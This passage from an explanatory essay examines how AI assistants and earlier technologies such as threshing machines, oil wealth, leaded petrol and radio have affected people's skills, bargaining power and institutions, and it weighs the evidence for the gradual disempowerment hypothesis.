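for everything that changed after 2022. Even if chatbots caused all of that, they would account for less than a third of the 28 points. Schleicher suggests several other causes: screens that take time away from longer reading, less reading for pleasure, and more absence from school since the pandemic. Science scores also count against a large effect of AI so far. They had been falling since 2009, but the OECD describes them as stable between 2022 and 2025, just as chatbots were spreading through schools.

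By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who used AI for specific schoolwork, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than pupils who did not. Weekly users of AI for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. This pattern would appear if AI does harm by replacing schoolwork, but also if pupils who already found science hard were more likely to ask for a summary. A single round of tests can't separate the two explanations.

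### Writing, calculators and older adults

People have worried about tools that do mental work since at least around 370 BC, when Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right that people who can write memorise less. But writing also let people build on arguments too long for anyone to remember, and hardly anybody would now give it up for a better memory.

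Calculators are a closer comparison because researchers have tested their effects. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was in fourth grade, at about age nine, when heavy use seemed to hold average pupils back in basic arithmetic. Calculators may therefore pose less risk to pupils who first learn to calculate without them.

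Technology may even protect thinking in later life. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had less cognitive impairment and slower decline. Learning to use a new device takes effort, and devices can keep people in touch with friends or remind them to take medicine. However, people whose memory is failing may stop using their phones, which would produce the same pattern. Most of these adults had finished their education long before they had such devices, so the result is weak evidence about children who have chatbots from the start.

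*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) accepts that earlier tools often reorganised mental work rather than reducing it, but argues that AI is different because it also weighs evidence and recommends what to do. The difference is real, since someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a pupil can paste a whole assignment into a chatbot. The history of writing and calculators is a good reason to doubt predictions of general mental decline, but a weaker reason to expect that people will keep practising judgement when a machine can make the judgements for them.

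### When individual losses become a social problem

Someone who can't add fractions without a chatbot has a private problem, perhaps a small one. Reliance on AI assistants becomes a social problem when too few people keep a skill that others depend on. This could happen slowly if newcomers to a profession stop learning the skill, even if the people who already have it never forget it.

Suppose that 3% of a profession's members leave each year and that no newcomer learns to do the work without AI. The share of today's skilled people who remain after 23 years is

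0.97²³ ≈ 0.50

so half of them have gone. About 74% are left after 10 years and 30% after 40. The calculation assumes that skilled people of all ages are equally likely to leave. If everyone instead worked for 33 years and then retired, and the profession had equal numbers of every age, half would be gone in about 17 years and all of them in 33. Disuse would speed things up as well. If another 2% of the remaining experts lost the skill each year because they no longer practised it, the number would halve in about 14 years.

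A loss of skill this slow leaves plenty of time to act, but it is easy to miss. The work still gets done, perhaps better than before, and the senior staff who could do it without AI are still employed. A profession would have to test people without AI to see the loss.

Unaided skill matters most when an outage interrupts work that can't wait. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, banks and shops could wait some hours for the power to return, but a surgeon halfway through an operation could not. Many organisations may also depend on the same few AI systems, so a failure could leave them all short of skilled people at once. A society needs enough members of a profession in the right places who can work without AI, though not every member has to be able to.

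Checking AI's work also takes skill. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) worry in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that human review of AI output could become obsolete as AI takes over more of the work of producing knowledge. In studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors who read scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and training in how AI works did not stop other doctors from being misled by bad advice. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost most in their ability to find errors, which a human checker would need.

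But a human checker who is worse than the machine may add little. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In such cases, learning what kinds of mistake the machine makes may be more useful than staying able to do the whole job without it. Human checking matters more where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and where no other test, such as a computer-checked proof, can catch them.

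Losing the ability to train successors would be the hardest loss to reverse. Beginners in many professions learn on simple tasks, such as writing routine code or reading straightforward scans, which are also easy to hand to AI. Textbooks would remain after the last experts were gone, but experienced people teach much of a craft by showing newcomers things they seldom write down. To recover the skill, a profession would have to rediscover some of it by trial and error.

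Many skills can fade without any of these problems. Few engineers today can work out a logarithm by hand, and they don't need to, because calculators are cheap, rarely all fail at once, and give answers that another calculator can check. Anyone who needed the old method could learn it from a book within days. Keeping every such skill alive would waste time that people could spend learning something more useful. It also wouldn't solve the separate problem of people losing influence once nobody needs their work.

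Where a skill matters, a profession can keep it without giving up the tool. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but it started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or attack satellite navigation. Hospitals could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. In the turnover example, if half the newcomers learned to work unaided and kept in practice, the skilled share of the profession would still be about 75% after 23 years and would never fall below half.

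## Machines that replace workers and the institutions that relied on them

People can keep their skills and still lose influence if a machine does their work more cheaply. Employers listen to their staff partly because a strike would cost them money. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which lets citizens make demands even where they can't vote. If machines met those needs, people could lose this influence even though courts and parliaments stayed open. England in the 1830s and modern oil states provide partial tests of this idea, and some researchers expect AI to weaken people's influence much more than in either case.

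### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in early nineteenth-century England spent much of the winter threshing, which meant beating harvested wheat with a hinged stick to separate the grain from the husks. This work could provide half their winter income. With a horse-powered threshing machine, one worker could do the work of five, and with a water-powered one the work of ten. In August 1830, riots against the machines began in Kent. Over the next two years, rioters across 45 counties broke machines, burned barns and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

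*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines whether threshing machines caused the unrest by comparing 9,674 parishes, using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also stirred up unrest, and some farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before. By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, whereas the simple comparison gave fewer than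 0.4.

An effect of 6.5 riots from one machine seems absurdly large when the average parish had 0.3. Much of the excess probably comes from missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those appear in the advertisements. If newspapers missed as many machines elsewhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect of a single machine is closer to

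6.5 × 36 / 320 ≈ 0.7 riots

Wheat-growing parishes may also have differed in other ways, such as how much labourers depended on winter work, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near factory towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that the machines did the most harm to people with no other way to earn a living.

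The army put down the riots. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, though only 19 were hanged. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that new technology spread more slowly in the riot areas for decades afterwards, but the published version omits this finding.

### Pay and votes in industrial Britain

Pay lagged behind output in the rest of the British economy too. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, or what pay could buy, rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60% to about half, and the share going to profits doubled. Between 1840 and 1900 wages grew faster than output, by 123% against 90%. Over the whole 120 years the two increased by similar amounts:

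Output per worker: 1.46 × 1.90 ≈ 2.8 times

Real wages: 1.12 × 2.23 ≈ 2.5 times

Workers nearly caught up in the end, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before pay rose much. Allen argues that the delay occurred because the new technology needed a lot of capital, which made profits high. In his account, owners reinvested those profits, and wages rose once investment had met this need.

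Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that their share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of the food and housing workers bought rose faster than the prices of the goods they made. The pause is therefore good evidence that most workers can gain little from economic growth for decades, but weaker evidence that machines moved income from workers to owners.

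Labourers could not vote, but they could frighten voters. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830. In March 1831, the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to extend the franchise, and the government called an election to win a safer majority. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) found that reformers gained more seats in that election in constituencies with more Swing riots within 10 kilometres. By their most cautious estimate, the riots accounted for about half of the reformers' overall gain. These constituencies had not favoured reform in the 1830 election, before most of the riots. The Reform Act of 1832 then roughly doubled the electorate, but farm labourers, who had done the rioting, did not get the vote until 1884.

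Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why a frightened elite would give away votes instead of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor people could gain 6 a year by revolting, after allowing for the destruction, and that the rich can afford to pay them 10 a year to keep the peace. If a revolt is possible only one year in five, the rich will pay only in those years, and the payments average

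10 × 1/5 = 2

This is less than 6, so the poor revolt. Giving them the vote prevents a revolt because they can then claim the 10 every year. If a revolt is possible four years in five, the payments average 8, so the rich can prevent one without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the best-organised socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

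In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich offer the poor money or votes because the poor could revolt. If an army of machines could put down any rising, a revolt would be worth nothing to the poor, and the rich would have no reason to offer either. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, so it can't show whether voters would keep their power once the threat of revolt had gone.

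Fear was one of several motives for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck find that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest influenced the Commons vote of March 1831.

Later in the century, industry needed workers more. Factories employed millions of people who could stop production by striking, and complicated machinery required workers who could read. Oded Galor and Omer Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that this need for educated workers led many factory owners to support state schooling. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in February 1918, during a war in which the army had conscripted millions of them. British workers recovered from the effects of the early machines largely because employers and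 the army needed them for new jobs. That may not happen again if AI can also do the new jobs.

### States that live on oil

In an oil state, the government's income hardly depends on its citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low, hand out jobs and pay for large security forces. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict a similar effect from AI.

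Many political scientists doubt that there is a general "resource curse". Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the curse appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and began keeping much more of the profit. That fits the idea that outside income frees rulers from depending on their citizens, but a pattern confined to a few decades is weak evidence for a general law. Norway, which had elections, strong unions and an effective tax system before it found oil in 1969, is still among the world's most democratic countries.

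The best evidence that taxes give citizens a voice comes from a randomised trial in a large Congolese city, described in Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). Officials collected property tax in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods and not in others. Only about 12% of owners paid, but residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were still about 5 percentage points, or nearly a third, more likely to attend public meetings or send the government an evaluation of its work. The trial measured how much citizens asked of the government, so it can't show whether the government gave them more.

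Rulers can also ignore people they need. Gulf states such as Qatar depend on foreign workers for most of their labour but give them few rights, because employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport them. Citizens, whose taxes the rulers do not need, get free healthcare and secure public jobs. The rulers still want their loyalty and rely on some of them as soldiers and officials. AI could remove the need for citizens in these roles too, which no oil state has experienced.

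### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case in six premises. Economies, cultures and states now give people more or less what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI will also pursue profitable aims that harm people more effectively than people do. Losses of influence in one area spread to the others. In the end, people may not control enough resources even to feed themselves, which the paper counts as an existential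 catastrophe.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the danger from machines that replace workers as a systemic risk, which arises from the way AI fits into society without any single actor intending it.

A firm that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper loses customers to its rivals, so each firm has a reason to replace people even if its managers would rather not. As wages shrink, households spend less, and companies pay more attention to other buyers. Managers also hand over decisions to AI about what to produce and where to invest. People could live on dividends if they owned the companies, but the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of shares. Shareholders with no other power would still depend on the state to protect their property.

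Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object in *AI as Normal Technology* that such changes take decades. Companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and factories took about 40 years to learn to use electric motors well. Regulation slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Slow change gives parliaments time to act, but it doesn't contradict a hypothesis about gradual loss. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because an AI agent can use the software an office already has. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that many people will end up supervising AI. This is a more serious challenge, since supervisors would keep the leverage that workers have now, though only as long as firms did better with them than without them.

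Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, because songs, customs and beliefs survived only if living people passed them on. A belief that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an outside commentary, praises this point and adds that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and much of what other AI systems read, that limit would no longer apply to harmful ideas. But the limit was always loose. Printers issued 28 editions of a witch-hunters' handbook when every author and reader was human. Nobody has shown that AI loosens the limit further, and this is the most speculative part of the argument.

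The state's dependence on people is easier to put into numbers. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions. Suppose, with invented rates, that a government takes 35% of wages and 20% of profits. If wages make up 60% of national income and profits 40%, the share of revenue that comes from wages is

(0.35 × 60) / (0.35 × 60 + 0.20 × 40) = 21 / 29 ≈ 72%

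If wages fall to 20% of national income, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages drops to about 30%, and the companies that run AI pay most of the rest. Ministers might then worry more about those companies leaving than about angry workers. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to suppress the crowds joined them, and the tsar fell within days. Protesters would have much less chance of winning over automated police.

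Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that favour them. Governments can relax labour laws to keep up with other countries, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may find it harder to agree on what to demand. Institutions can normally restrain one another, as when a government regulates a monopoly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of them at once. They also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because any firm or country that held back would fall behind. Māori tribes faced much the same choice when deciding whether to acquire muskets.

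*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a more violent ending, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and rights violations each do limited harm but weaken a society's ability to cope, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that many small faults can combine into a large one, but engineers repaired the damage within a day. The claim that the collapse would be permanent therefore needs much more support than the claim that harms can combine.

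### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. People have often fought back against machines. The Luddites wrecked textile machinery in 1811–12, two decades before the Swing riots. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than farm labourers did. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. Fear of advanced AI might even lead people to stop it before it arrives.

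The Swing riots only partly support this objection. They helped to bring about reform, but the army defeated the rioters, and the new votes went to other people. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that activism would be the only means of influence left to people who could not contribute to the economy. He said democracies full of unemployed activists might then be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted civil liberties.

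Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking for 148 days in 2023, when studios could not get scripts without them. A strike by people no employer needs would achieve much less. Resistance therefore looks most likely to succeed early, and any gains would have to last after people lose their bargaining power. Jedlička argues that the change would not be smooth, which is probably right, but also concedes that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it.

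### AI in courts, journals and public agencies

AI could weaken an institution even if it keeps all its staff. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that courts, universities and the press depend on expertise, deliberation and relationships between people. Staff who lean on AI lose expertise, and when it gives them a ready answer, they cut short the arguments in which they would find mistakes and rethink their aims. People who consult a machine also spend less time with one another, so they have fewer chances to build trust. Hartzog and Silbey call current AI a "death sentence" for such institutions. They give good reasons to expect some damage, but hardly any measurements to support so strong a conclusion.

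Researchers have measured how much AI-written text reaches these institutions, usually by tracking words that chatbots overuse. This method works for large collections of text but can't reliably show whether AI wrote a particular document. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. In a later study, Liang and colleagues (2025) put the share at about 18% for complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. Both shares are probably higher now. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases in which somebody had relied on material that AI had invented, such as nonexistent rulings.

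A rapid increase in the volume of text can do harm even if every document is honest, because institutions have long treated effort as a sign of quality. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that scientists who began using AI to write produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Sophisticated prose had previously been a sign of a better paper, but in AI-assisted papers it was associated with lower quality, so editors lost a quick way to decide which papers deserved attention.

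Easier writing also helps people whom institutions used to shut out. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can now use AI to write a clear complaint. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that consumers whose complaints appeared to be AI-assisted were more likely to get compensation or another remedy, though people who use AI may also be more determined. None of these studies shows that a court or agency has stopped doing its job. Longer delays or more wrong decisions would be better evidence of damage than the amount of AI text.

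### Jobs so far

If AI were already reducing employers' need for people, the effect would probably appear first in the hiring of beginners. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, the same team had reported a relative fall of 13%. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not noticeably dropped.

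Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs where AI can do little of the work. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Programming is highly exposed to AI but was also vulnerable to those changes, so it is hard to separate the causes of a decline in programming jobs.

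A general slump can't by itself explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than others in the United States and France, so AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career. This falls far short of disempowerment, because employers still need most of their workers and losing the votes of young programmers would still matter to a government.

### What would count as evidence

The hypothesis would gain more support if wages supplied a falling share of national income and tax revenue for many years while output grew, and if governments then paid less attention to what most voters wanted. Job losses alone would not confirm it, because earlier machines also destroyed jobs and workers later recovered. A fall in workers' share of income could take decades to judge, since Allen's estimates suggest that it once fell for about half a century and then returned to its old level. Kulveit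 and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and how much of the work of culture and government AI takes over. The number of people a state needs to run its police and army is also worth tracking, because soldiers who refuse orders have been a last check on rulers.

The hypothesis would look much weaker if AI did most of the work in some country and its people could still vote out the government, tax the AI companies and keep receiving the money after the protests had stopped. The economic part of the argument would look weaker if wages kept their share of income while AI spread through most workplaces. Supporters could reply that the decline has yet to begin, so they should say in advance how much work AI would have to take over before they would expect to see a loss of influence.

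## What the cases have in common and where they differ

It is too early to know how AI will affect people's skills or influence, but the older cases show how long such damage took to appear and whether anyone repaired it. Three of the seven cases take two rows in the table below, because they cover technologies with different outcomes. The years run from when the technology came into wide use in the society concerned. Harm counts as recognised once the authorities, or the people with most to lose, accepted that it was happening. All the dates are rough. Moving the start of wide coal use from 1850 to 1800, for example, would add 50 years to the figures for fossil fuels.

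| Technology | Condition affected | Years to damage | Years to recognition | Repaired? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muskets | Institutions (limits on war) | 0 | 0 | Replaced by a balance of arms after about 10 years | Fairly strong |
| Steel axes | Institutions (older men's authority) | Unclear | Unclear | People partly adapted | Weak |
| Printing press | Institutions (religious authority) | About 40 | About 40 | Replaced 131 years after Luther's theses | Good for the Reformation, weak for the wars |
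| Fossil fuels | Climate | Over 100 | About 140 | No | Very strong for warming, weak for state failure |
| CFCs | Climate (ozone layer) | About 25 | About 35 | Recovering | Very strong |
| Leaded petrol | Cognitive capacity | 0 | About 50 | Stopped, but permanent for those exposed | Strong for IQ, weak for instability |
| German radio | Institutions (elections) | Under 10 | Warning came first | Rebuilt in West Germany after 1945 | Good for votes, weak for the dictatorship |
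| Mobile internet | Institutions (trust) | Under 10 | About 10 | No, though some lost trust was undeserved | Good for trust, weak for lasting harm |
| AI assistants | Cognitive capacity | Not shown for a population | Under 3, as a risk | Open | Mixed for individuals, none for populations |
| Machines that replace workers | Institutions (bargaining power) | About 20 for threshing machines | About 20 | Wages nearly caught up by 1900; open for AI | Fairly strong for riots, weak for AI |

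People who lose power usually notice at once. The harm from CFCs, lead and carbon dioxide took between 35 and 140 years to be accepted, because nobody could see it without instruments. CFCs are a partial exception, since two chemists warned of the harm before anyone had measured ozone loss. But early recognition did not guarantee a remedy. Māori tribes knew what muskets could do and bought them anyway, and emissions have kept rising in the more than three decades since governments signed the first climate treaty.

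Governments have nearly eliminated only two of these technologies, CFCs and lead in petrol. Both were ingredients that a few companies made, and people could keep their refrigerators and cars without them. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask of any harmful technology whether the harm comes from the whole product or from a removable part.

No society restored a damaged institution to exactly its old form. West Germany came closest. It returned to free elections and independent courts, but under a new constitution and after losing a war. Replacements took from a decade to more than a century, and often came too late to help the people who had lost most.

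The evidence tends to be strongest for the smaller effects, such as a few lost IQ points or a few percentage points of the vote, and weakest for wars and unstable governments. Warming and ozone loss are exceptions, large effects with strong evidence, because physics and chemistry explain them. No technology in these cases brought down a large state by itself.

### Do rules catch up with technology?

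The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922 that culture takes time to catch up with inventions and that the delay, which he called *cultural lag*, causes social problems (LibreTexts, *Ogburns Theory*). His most detailed example was industrial accidents. One estimate he used was about 25,000 deaths in the United States in 1913, and 700,000 injuries that kept people from work for at least four weeks. Injured workers had to sue their employers, which could take years, until states passed laws that made compensation almost automatic. Germany had adopted such a scheme in 1884, so a lack of ideas did not cause the delay. Ogburn thought one common obstacle was that a single group suffers from the problem, but the whole society has to agree to the change.

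His theory implies that harm builds up after a new technology arrives and ends when the rules catch up. Leaded petrol fits well, since it harmed children for half a century and the harm fell once governments limited lead. The slow growth of religious toleration and learned journals after printing also fits. German radio does not, because the state had rules for broadcasting from the start, and Hitler's government inherited its control of the stations. The Musket Wars don't fit either, because no new rule ended their large campaigns. The theory is better at explaining why a response comes late than at predicting whether it will work.

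It is also hard to say when a rule has "caught up". In 1550 a Catholic bishop might have said that Europe lacked adequate censorship, while a Lutheran printer might have said that it lacked freedom of worship. Ogburn admitted that such judgements were often a matter of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received Ogburn's idea, reports that critics attacked it for being subjective in this way. The study also reports that the idea let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

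In *Social Sustainability, Past and Future*, the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw (2020) makes a stronger claim about information technology. He argues that states could manage large populations partly because information passed slowly between groups and somebody controlled much of it, which kept each group's members agreed on basic values. The internet removes those barriers. It also makes a claim's source harder to trace, and he thinks this could eventually undermine all social institutions.

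The Catholic Church's loss of control over books fits this account, as does the fall in trust where 3G arrived without censorship. But in Germany and Rwanda, radio did damage while it was tightly controlled, and 3G raised confidence in government in the eight least corrupt countries. Van der Leeuw also concedes that the decline of state power is partly due to older causes. Free information seems most dangerous to institutions that depended on people not knowing something, which would explain why the effects of 3G differed.

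Critics of all such theories reply that people decide what a technology does to them. LibreTexts distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology governs how a society is organised, from soft determinism, in which it drives change but people can still influence the result. Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with earlier technologies in the essay *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* and argues that outcomes depend less on what a technology can do than on the institutions that govern it.

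Much of the evidence supports the soft version. The same German transmitters first hurt the Nazis and then helped them, and the Turkish pupils who got hints from a chatbot avoided most of the harm that ready answers did to other pupils. But people's influence has limits. Lead damages a child's brain under any government, so people can only choose how much lead to release. The harm also often falls on people who did not make the choice, and no Māori tribe could have chosen peace by itself.

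### Why some societies get stuck

A technology can also become hard to give up because people have built so much around it. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (*Evolution of the polycrisis*, 2023) call this an "Anthropocene trap", after a proposed name for the present age of human influence on the planet. A trap starts with something useful, such as antibiotics. Its use spreads, people come to depend on it, and the harm stays hidden because it is distant or poorly monitored. By the time the harm is obvious, changing course is very difficult. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues list 14 traps, including fossil-fuel infrastructure, chemical pollution, misinformation and automation that no longer serves human needs, and judge that 12 may already have reached this last stage.

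Fossil fuels fit this description almost exactly. The arms race between Māori tribes also resembles a trap, although the researchers reserve the term for problems that span continents. CFCs and leaded petrol had all the features of a trap, yet governments got rid of nearly all of both. People still know how to make leaded petrol, which fits the researchers' argument that a technology, once invented, is unlikely to disappear entirely, but drivers no longer use it. A theory of traps also needs to explain why governments succeeded in these two cases, and the availability of substitutes probably explains much of the difference.

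The anthropologist Joseph Tainter looks for the cause of collapse in how societies solve problems. They add specialists, rules and organisations, starting with the solutions that achieve the most for the fewest resources, so later solutions take more resources and achieve less. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives the example of American dairy farmers, who raised the yield of each cow by 50% between 1850 and 1910 while their output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. A society that uses ever more resources for smaller gains has little left for the next emergency. It may then collapse, survive by becoming simpler, or find more energy to support further complexity. Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, expected falling returns to limit how well modern societies could deal with global change.

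Tainter's theory implies that the response to each new problem should take more resources and achieve less than the last. Climate policy partly fits, because it has added annual conferences, carbon accounts and border charges while emissions remain near a record high. The theory also helps explain why climate policy is difficult, since complex institutions depend on energy that comes mostly from fossil fuels.

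The ozone treaty does not fit Tainter's theory, because although it also added committees and a fund, its estimated benefits far exceeded its costs. Removing lead from petrol made the fuel simpler, if anything. Muskets harmed Māori society through an arms race, and there is no sign that Māori institutions had first become too expensive to run. Tainter accepts that complexity has on balance left people better off, citing longer lives and better health. His theory concerns how a society weakens over generations, so it may help to explain why some societies cope badly with a new technology, but it does not explain the damage itself.

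### How damage spreads from one condition to another

In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue that crises will increasingly combine. They point to three long-term trends: the economy is growing relative to the natural systems it uses, connections between places are becoming denser and faster, and countries are coming to rely on the same technologies and practices. Pressure can build for years in several systems, until each fails suddenly and the failures make one another worse.

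Their main example is 2008. Oil rose from 90 dollars a barrel to nearly 150 in the first half of the year. In their account, expensive petrol helped push Americans with long commutes and weak finances into defaulting on their mortgages, and banks around the world held securities based on those loans. Food had already become much more expensive, and the price of oil raised the cost of growing it. Several countries banned food exports. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the financial crisis. Central banks and governments stopped it with trillions of dollars, so the institutions needed for the rescue still worked.

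The theory is difficult to test against muskets or printing because, by its own account, past crises were mostly more local. Leaded petrol was worldwide but caused no sudden crisis. Warming fits best, since a drought in one exporting country can raise bread prices on another continent. One objection is that crises also prompt people to adapt. Homer-Dixon and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure solutions will now keep ahead of problems, and that a worldwide crisis would leave fewer unharmed places to send help. They also accept that connections can speed up repairs. Spain, for example, restarted its grid in April 2025 partly with electricity from France and Morocco.

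*Polycrisis* is a popular word for crises that worsen one another. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, distinguish three ways crises can be connected. One cause may affect several systems, as when exhaust from leaded petrol both harmed children's brains and warmed the climate. Damage may spread from one system to the next. Or it may return to the system where it started and make the original problem worse.

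A small calculation shows why this last kind, a feedback, deserves attention. Suppose that damage to institutions lowers cognitive capacity because schools deteriorate, and that institutions then suffer again because people judge policies less well. Let every point lost by institutions cost *a* points of cognitive capacity, and every point lost there cost institutions another *b* points. If institutions first lose *L* points, their total loss is

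L + abL + (ab)²L + … = L / (1 − ab)

With invented values of L = 10, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, institutions eventually lose 12.5 points and cognitive capacity loses 6.25. If ab is 0.5, institutions lose 20 points, twice L. They lose 50 if ab is 0.8 and 100 if it is 0.9, so when ab is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the result. At ab = 1 the sum has no limit, so in practice the decline continues until nothing is left to lose or something outside the calculation stops it.

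The formula also covers cases where damage to one condition leads people to strengthen another, as when the ozone hole led governments to agree on a treaty. In these cases ab is negative. With ab = −0.5, an initial loss of 10 shrinks to about 6.7.

Some of the links between climate, institutions and cognitive capacity are real. Climate can affect institutions through armed conflict, though other causes of conflict probably matter more. Institutions affect the climate, as the Montreal Protocol shows. They also affect cognitive capacity, because regulators who delayed limits on lead left more children exposed. The evidence that cognitive capacity affects institutions is weaker, and comes mainly from studies of lead and crime and of Italian television and voting. None of the seven cases includes a test of a direct link between climate and cognitive capacity.

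Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any pair of conditions. That would require a common scale for, say, the health of a court system and a population's ability to reason, and the fractions would probably change as the damage grew. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues scored all 182 possible effects of one trap on another, and judged that 45% made the other trap worse and 3% made it milder. But three of the researchers based these scores on their own expertise, and the scores don't measure the size of an effect. Lawrence and colleagues describe knowledge of how global risks cause one another as "shallow". Worrying about feedbacks is therefore reasonable, but nobody can say whether the world is close to a runaway feedback.

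### Technologies that made societies stronger

A list of technologies chosen for their benefits would look very different. Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet* that vaccination programmes had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, mostly of small children. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimated in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that fertiliser made with nitrogen from the air fed about 48% of humanity. Homer-Dixon and colleagues warn that farming depends heavily on fossil fuels, but agree that the cheap food it produces has enormously improved human welfare.

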